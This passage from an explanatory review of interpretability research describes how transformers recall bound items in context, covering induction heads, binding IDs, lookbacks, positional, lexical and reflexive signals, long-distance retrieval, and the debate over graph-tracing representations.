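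To find out which layer was responsible, the team combined weights from different points in the same run. Giving earlier versions of the network the final second layer changed their behaviour little, except before the initial jump. When the team fixed the first layer at some point in training and let the second layer keep changing, the behaviour stayed as it was at that point. So the shift happened almost entirely in the first layer. Its heads had attended to the previous token, which put information about each character at the position of its label. Later they attended to their own position, so that position held information about the label but not the character before it. The second-layer heads still matched and copied, but they now matched the final character to the label itself.

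To investigate why recall appeared at all if another strategy was going to replace it, Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences with reshuffled labels, where only true recall works. The network got stuck on a plateau. It learned recall quickly when they gave it the original network's second layer from the end of training and kept that layer fixed. The layer was still useful for recall, even though it had become part of the skip-trigram strategy.

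That layer might have been useful because of the earlier period of recall. To rule this out, the team took second layers from a network trained only on sequences that the skip-trigram strategy could solve. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences also made recall possible, while earlier and later ones did not. Once the skip-trigram strategy had fully formed, further training on the original data no longer produced recall. The slower skip-trigram strategy first helps recall by building a second layer that both can use, then displaces recall. The team calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

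The researchers reproduced this in a small model that extends the product of three vectors. Its two strategies share two of their vectors and compete over the third. One strategy, recall, rises and then fades, and the other briefly gets worse while recall is forming. The researchers had not noticed this temporary worsening in the real network, but they found it when they rechecked its loss curves.

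Recall was probably replaced because it required a harder match. The final image and the one in the context were usually different drawings of the same character, whereas a label always looks the same. When Singh and colleagues used the identical image in both places, recall persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network trained this way. If every sequence has new pairings, the skip-trigram strategy has nothing to store, so this kind of decline is mainly a risk when some pairings recur, as they do in ordinary text.

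### Testing at more than one checkpoint

In the middle of the transition that Singh and colleagues studied, the network has two working strategies of about equal strength, so its accuracy is 50 percent when the labels are swapped. Someone with only a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) from that moment in training might conclude that the network is guessing between the two labels. Two further tests separate the strategies. One uses labels that have no stored link to the characters, so only recall from the context can succeed. The other removes the matching character but leaves its label, so only the stored link helps.

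Testing only the finished network can also miss solutions it used earlier in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found that cutting the first layer's direct path to the output made almost no difference to the finished network, but that this path helped lower the loss at earlier checkpoints, perhaps through fixed skip-trigrams.

Nor is it safe to choose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained two-layer networks on a related task with three different rules for labelling 64 items. The context showed four items labelled by one of the rules, and the network had to apply that rule to another item. With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, each with a new circuit:

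| Accuracy | What the network used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | the query alone |
| about 75% | the query and the labels in the context, without the items they belonged to |
| 100% | the query and the full pairs, joined in the first layer |

In models with several heads, different circuits formed in parallel and the steps in accuracy largely disappeared, but the attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve can therefore hide sudden changes in the mechanism, and finding them requires measuring each head at closely spaced checkpoints.

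## How pretrained language models recall bound items

In the fig example, the last token is the cue itself. The prompt "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam; Tim loves" is slightly harder because its last token, "loves", came before both "pie" and "jam". An induction head that matched only this token would attend to both foods, so the model also has to use the preceding token, "Tim".

The model could find "jam" by comparing names and locating the clause that contains "Tim", much as the two-layer circuit finds the 7 that follows "fig". Or it could use Tim's position as the second person in the list to fetch the second food. Both methods give the same answer on any prompt of this kind, so measuring accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. Researchers call the link between "Tim" and "jam" a binding, and much of their work on pretrained models investigates what information the model uses to locate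 the right binding.

### Repeated phrases

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested a stripped-down version of the "Tim loves" prompt on seven pretrained models. Each prompt contained five three-token episodes, separated by 200 random tokens. The episodes shared a middle token, which played the role of "loves", but had different first and last tokens. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode. Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and RecurrentGemma gave the right ending the highest probability for most positions of the episode, while two Mamba models were less reliable. The endings of the other episodes often got some extra probability too, which suggests that the shared middle token alone has an effect.

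The team then disabled the heads with the highest induction scores in the four transformers. This often made the models spread their probability more evenly over the five endings, and disabling random heads generally had a smaller effect. So induction heads seem to contribute to this kind of recall in pretrained models, but the measured effects are small. In a simpler version with one repeated token, disabling induction heads lowered the probability of that token's earlier successors more than disabling random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons, by at most 0.0002. Random tokens contain little to suggest that a repetition is coming, so the results show a tendency rather than how a model answers a question.

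Answers to questions are also harder to explain with induction alone. In "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam. Who loves jam?", the answer "Tim" comes before the cue "jam", so copying the token after the earlier "jam" doesn't help.

### Binding IDs

An early account of how models answer such questions comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Their main prompts state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model adds the same tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. If $c$ and $a$ are the cue and answer of pair $k$, the vectors at their positions are

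$$z_c = f(c) + b_k, \qquad z_a = g(a) + b'_k ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ encode the items and $b_k$ and $b'_k$ encode the tag. The tag depends on which pair it is and not on the items in it. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by patching vectors in LLaMA-30B. They replaced the vectors at "France" with those of the first country in another prompt, which was about different people. When asked about Alice, the model answered with the new country's capital. Alice did not occur in the other prompt, so the new country's vectors could not have contained "Alice", and the model must have linked her to that country through something else.

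In another test, they averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the first and second tags, and used it to swap the tags. The table gives accuracy according to the original pairings:

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| the countries' | 0% | 3% |
| the people's | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

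The score compares only the two candidate answers, so 0 percent means the model always chose the other person's country. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairings, as the account predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, tags estimated from the same task gave 88 percent accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent, and random vectors gave 31 percent, which is about chance. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, and their account fit smaller models less well. Moving two tags close together reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, as if the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. Long lists could cause the same problem if many tags have to share the same space.

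A model can store "second pair" in a vector as it processes the list, then use that information later without the position encoding. The idea that tags record order is therefore compatible with a result from Feng and Steinhardt. They changed the position encodings so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have traded places, and the answers stayed almost the same. The tags were already part of the vectors by then.

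### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces in more detail how the model gets from the list to the answer. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The model repeatedly uses a step the paper calls a lookback. It puts one copy of some reference information, the address, at an earlier token, next to the content it may need later, and another copy, the pointer, at a later token. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the content to the later token.

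The reference information here is an ordering ID, which records whether a character, container or drink came first or second. Answering the question takes two lookbacks:

1. The last position uses the ordering IDs of the character and the container to fetch the ordering ID of the drink.
2. It then uses the drink's ordering ID to fetch the drink itself.

The best evidence comes from patching the vector at the last position of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose the original story contains beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In the source story, the right answer is tea, which comes first. When Prakash and colleagues patched the source story's vector into the original at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea". The vector therefore encodes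 the drink's place in the list at first, and the drink itself only in later layers.

All 80 test cases were stories that the model had answered correctly, and each had only two characters. The team found similar patterns in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Prakash and colleagues say that lookbacks differ fundamentally from induction heads. In an induction circuit, information about a token moves only to the next position, whereas a lookback copies the same information both to where the content is and to where the model needs it. The queries do form differently, since an induction head can form its query directly from the repeated "fig", but an ordering ID for "Tim" has to come from the earlier "Tim". The final step is much the same in both. A query and a key match because they have a common source, and the head passes on other content from the matching position.

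*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) provides some support for this account from other models. It uses prompts that assign colours to two items, and measures how well a classifier can read each item's colours from the vector at the target item. The target's own colours led the other item's by only 0.07 in Qwen and 0.09 in Pythia, and the lead vanished within about 16 filler sentences. The models therefore seem to read the binding again from its source when a question requires it, rather than store it permanently at the item.

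### An early limit on longer lists

A system of order tags has to keep many positions distinct when the list is long. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that this was difficult for GPT-2 small. Their prompts listed 3 to 20 objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to name the missing one. It did so less reliably as the list grew. The task requires the model to select one item from a list, but it is not cue-answer recall, because nothing in the prompt is paired with the missing object.

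In GPT-2 small, the output of certain heads in layers 7 and 8 keeps a later head from copying particular items. Merullo and colleagues found that regions of a three-dimensional subspace of this output correspond to different items in the list. Moving the output within this subspace changed which item the later head attended to. With a few items, each had its own region, but at around nine or ten, the regions became small and started to break up.

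The researchers then set the three components to values from the region for the right object. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent on lists of three. On lists of eight it rose to about 51 percent, which matches the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of about four. The intervention isn't a practical remedy because it uses the right answer to choose the region. But it shows that much of the failure came from choosing the wrong place in the list, since the later head could often copy the right object once it had a better signal. Accuracy improved much less on the longest lists, as one would expect if the map had reached its capacity.

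### Three signals in one model

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested newer models on lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three items. They found that order was only one of three kinds of information the last position could use to find the answer:

- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, such as "the second group".
- The lexical mechanism uses the identity of the cue, such as "the group with Ann".
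- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer token itself.

In the reflexive mechanism, the model finds the answer by using a pointer to the answer itself, because a position can only attend to itself and earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the position of "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, but the position of "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, its position picks up this pointer, and the last position then uses it to find "Tim".

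#### Making the signals disagree

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which they point to different items. In one example, the original prompt asks what Tim loves and the source prompt asks what Ann loves:

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
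| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The right answers are tea and pie. The researchers took the vector at the last position of the source prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original. The output shows what the vector contained:

| Information in the patched vector | Output on the original prompt |
|---|---|
| the second place in the list | jam |
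| the cue "Ann" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| nothing that affects the choice | tea |

The output "pie" is ambiguous, because the patched vector might already contain the answer to the source prompt. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed that answer to one that did not occur in the original prompt, such as "cod". The model then didn't output "cod", which suggests that the vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the original prompt. One layer later, the same patch did produce "cod", which rules out the explanation that the model never outputs foods missing from its prompt.

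#### How the mix varies

The team tested nine instruction-tuned models from 2024, with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three from the Gemma 2 family, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. They tested only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten tasks, which also covered subjects such as laboratory experiments, sports and Python dictionaries. The evidence therefore covers a broad range of models and tasks, but not every combination of them.

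The pattern was similar throughout. The model nearly always followed the positional signal when the patched vector pointed to the first or last place in the list. For middle places in a list of 20 groups, the signal determined the output in only about 20 percent of cases in Gemma 2 2B. Many other outputs matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the positional one, so the signal seemed to give the model only an approximate location.

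In the middle of the list, the lexical and reflexive signals became more important, and their balance depended on the answer's position within its group. The models relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first, as in "Who loves tea?", and mainly on the cue's identity when it came last. They relied on both when the answer came between two cues.

Adding more groups weakened the positional signal in the middle of the list. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter ones with filler to the same length. The results changed little, which means the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. Classifiers trained on the models' vectors were also worse at distinguishing positions in the middle than at the ends. This resembles the crowded map in GPT-2 small, although the newer models can also use other signals.

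On the boxes task, the last position gets most of the information it needs through the repeated cue. Preventing it from attending to the cue in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 percent. Also blocking attention to the token after the cue reduced accuracy to 8 percent.

The team then blocked attention from the repeated cue to the items in the list. When the answer came after the cue in its group, accuracy stayed at 90 percent. This is expected if the cue's identity is enough to find the answer, as in the induction circuit. When the answer came first, blocking attention to the cue's earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 percent, because the model could no longer pick up the reflexive pointer.

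#### What 95 percent agreement means

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how strongly the model favours the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf 1\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf 1\{i = i_R\} .$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$, so it can spread over neighbouring groups. The other two terms each favour a single group. The researchers fitted the weights to data from patched runs of Gemma 2 2B on the music task, with 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices. They used 70 percent of the combinations for fitting and kept the rest for validation and testing.

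The average agreement of 95 percent measures the similarity between probability distributions (one minus their Jensen-Shannon divergence), not how often the formula picks the model's answer. With two candidate answers, for example, an 80/20 percent split and a 55/45 percent split have a similarity of about 0.95. The formula also predicts averages over many prompts, which are smoother than the model's output on any one prompt.

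Comparing the score with simpler versions of the formula is more informative:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| no positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| no lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| no reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
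| positional only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full formula's 0.95 and the 0.44 average for a purely positional account. But that account puts all its probability on one group, which the score penalises heavily. Allowing the positional signal to spread raises the average to 0.76, so the increase from 0.76 to 0.95 is the fairest measure of what the other two signals add. On a second task and with Qwen2.5 7B, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

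These numbers describe how a model resolves a conflict that normal prompts don't contain. A signal the model doesn't follow in a conflict may still contribute when all the signals agree. In tests where the positional signal pointed to the same group as one of the others, the model consistently chose that group. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same kind of conflict to study the effect of different position encodings. It divides the share of outputs that follow the positional signal by the combined share that follow the other two.

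### Where the accounts agree

All three accounts describe a model that labels the items in a list as it reads them and later finds the answer by matching a label. They differ mainly in what the label contains:

| Account | What identifies the right pair | Number of pairs or groups tested |
|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs | an abstract tag for each pair | 2 or 3 |
| Lookbacks | order of mention | 2 |
| Mixing Mechanisms | order of mention, the cue's identity and a pointer to the answer | 3 to 20 |

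*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) treats the ordering ID and the positional mechanism as the same thing. The binding ID is less specific, because Feng and Steinhardt number the tags by pair but don't claim that the model computes them by counting.

List length explains much of the apparent disagreement. In a list of two, every pair is either first or last, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order dominates in those positions. Swapping two tags can therefore reverse nearly every answer, even if the model also has information about the names. The result from short lists was correct, but it didn't extend to the middle of longer ones.

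The lexical mechanism most resembles the induction circuit of small models, since both match the cue's identity and pass on other information from the matching position. A pretrained model can use this match and still rely on item order at the ends of the list. Finding a lexical signal therefore doesn't show that it determined a particular answer.

### Recall over long distances

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. The mix of mechanisms in Gemma 2 2B changed little when the filler increased the number of tokens up to tenfold. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal was weaker, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt.

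*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* studies longer distances in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of its measurements bears directly on "Tim loves". In that prompt, "pie" follows a one-token match, "loves", while "jam" follows a two-token match, "Tim loves". For passages of 2,048 tokens from novels, Mistral-7B's distance-corrected attention ratios, where 1 means no preference, were:

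| Heads | After a one-token match | After a two-token match | After three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by attention | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Head 0 in layer 18 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Head 6 in layer 20 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |

On average, a two-token match thus draws more than twice as much attention as a one-token match, and in the two heads shown it draws about eight times as much. This difference would be enough to favour "jam" over "pie" without any record of order. Matching a third token adds much less attention on average, and reduces it in the layer 18 head.

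The heads that read distant text also do more than compare the last few words. The paper examined cases where 16 such heads selected a useful earlier occurrence of the current word, while a rule based on the longest matching phrase selected a different one. In almost four fifths of these cases, the word before the occurrence the heads selected differed from the word before the current one. For example, the heads used "to tell the coach" to complete "to pay the", probably because both phrases came from the same scene. The study didn't disable any of these heads, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on them.

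#### Words, descriptions and timing

Over long distances, recall depended on repeating the exact word. The paper hid a seven-digit code in a long text, with a word that identified it and three similar codes as competitors. The question either repeated the word or described the same thing in other words:

| Model and distance | Exact word | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 72 of 81 | 6 of 81 |
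| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 15 of 16 | 7 of 81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 128,000 tokens | 77 of 82 | 0 of 82 |

When the code was only about 1,000 tokens back, the models retrieved it from a description in 89 to 99 percent of cases, so they could interpret the descriptions. The two smaller models' long-distance scores rose to about 70 percent when they could first write down the name of the described thing. This suggests that the models had to turn the description into a word before they could use it as a cue.

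These results are compatible with the weaker lexical signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in padded lists. Their patches tested which signal the model follows when several point to different answers. The hidden codes tested only whether the model finds the answer, and a weakened lexical match can be enough for that when no other signal points to a different answer.

Mistral-7B also needed access to the passage when it read the cue. In another test with three competitors, the passage was hidden until a certain point in the question. The model found the code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible one token before the cue word, and in none when it became visible one token after. This fits the attention-blocking tests in Gemma, where most of the information reached the last position through the repeated cue.

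The exact position encoding of distant text, by contrast, hardly mattered. Mistral-7B still found single hidden codes when the researcher assigned all distant tokens to the same position. In a small test of 40 questions, it even identified which of two distant mentions came first 75 percent of the time. As in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, the vectors already contained some information about order.

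#### What a distant value must contain

Matching is only half of the lookup, so the paper also left the keys of distant tokens intact and replaced their values. In one document of about 8,000 tokens, this had the following effect on Mistral-7B's loss, which was 1.92 with the real values:

| Distant values replaced with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| zeros | 0.82 |
| a code for the token at that position | 0.44 |
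| codes for the wrong tokens | 2.8 to 3.1 |

Token identity thus accounts for about half of what the distant values contribute. Wrong values do far more harm than empty ones because the heads still attend to the matching positions and copy whatever value is there.

An approximate value wasn't enough to recall the hidden codes. When the paper used artificial values generated outside the model, between 70 and 99 percent of the attention on distant text still went to the right passage, but the model didn't recover the code in any of 16 documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, artificial values raised the average loss by only 0.017. Neither the attention pattern nor the loss would have shown that retrieval had failed completely.

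When the researcher used keys and values that the model had computed from the passage without any of the preceding text, the model recovered every code in contexts of 32,000 to a million tokens. A usable value therefore has to be in the form that the model itself produces, but much of the wider context can be missing when the model computes it.

### The dispute over graph tracing

Some prompts define a network of links between words. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk on it, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. Llama-3.1-8B was given only the resulting sequence. After about 1,000 words, it put roughly 90 percent of its probability on the current word's neighbours.

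Park and colleagues also averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and projected the averages onto two dimensions. The words formed a grid like the one the walk followed. Their main evidence that the model uses this grid is that the vectors of neighbouring words became most similar shortly before accuracy rose rapidly. This timing suggests that the context first reorganises the model's representations to reflect the grid, and that the model then uses this structure to make predictions.

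Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that an induction circuit can solve the task by recalling earlier word pairs, without representing the grid as a whole. This works because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so if "bird" followed "apple" once, it is always a valid next word after "apple".

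Arditi tested this by disabling heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Grid in the averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the grid remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions. The result for previous-token heads is less decisive because removing them damaged both the grid and the copied information that induction heads need, so it doesn't show which loss reduced accuracy.

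Arditi also explains why a grid would appear even if the model never used it. The word that a previous-token head copies from is always a neighbour in this task. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector then contains some of each neighbour. To test whether this is enough, Arditi gave every word a random vector $e_i$ and mixed in the average of its neighbours once:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j ,$$

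where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it. In the real model, too, the vector for a word tended to lie between the average for that word and the average for the one before it.

This calculation shows that a grid can arise as a by-product, but it does not show that this happened in Llama. As Arditi acknowledges, a real head passes on only part of a vector and may transform it. Previous-token heads are also active from the start of the sequence, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) may help explain this delay. It proposes that the vectors for each word gradually converge as the context grows, and that transformers are biased towards representations that vary little between neighbours.

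A model could also score 100 percent on the accuracy measure without recalling any earlier pair or representing the grid. Walks on the grid can go in either direction, so the word before the current one is always a valid next word, and the model could always repeat it. Llama's low accuracy at the beginning suggests that it didn't rely on this shortcut, but a better test would exclude that word from the valid answers.

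According to *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a blog post by Ransome reproduced Arditi's findings and extended the analysis to other graphs. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome presents this work as reconciling the two positions. A harder question is whether a model can use the grid for tasks it can't solve by recalling pairs. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models often can't use such structures flexibly, even when their vectors encode them. This supports Arditi's explanation for graph tracing, although representations formed in context may matter more in tasks where copying an earlier successor isn't enough.
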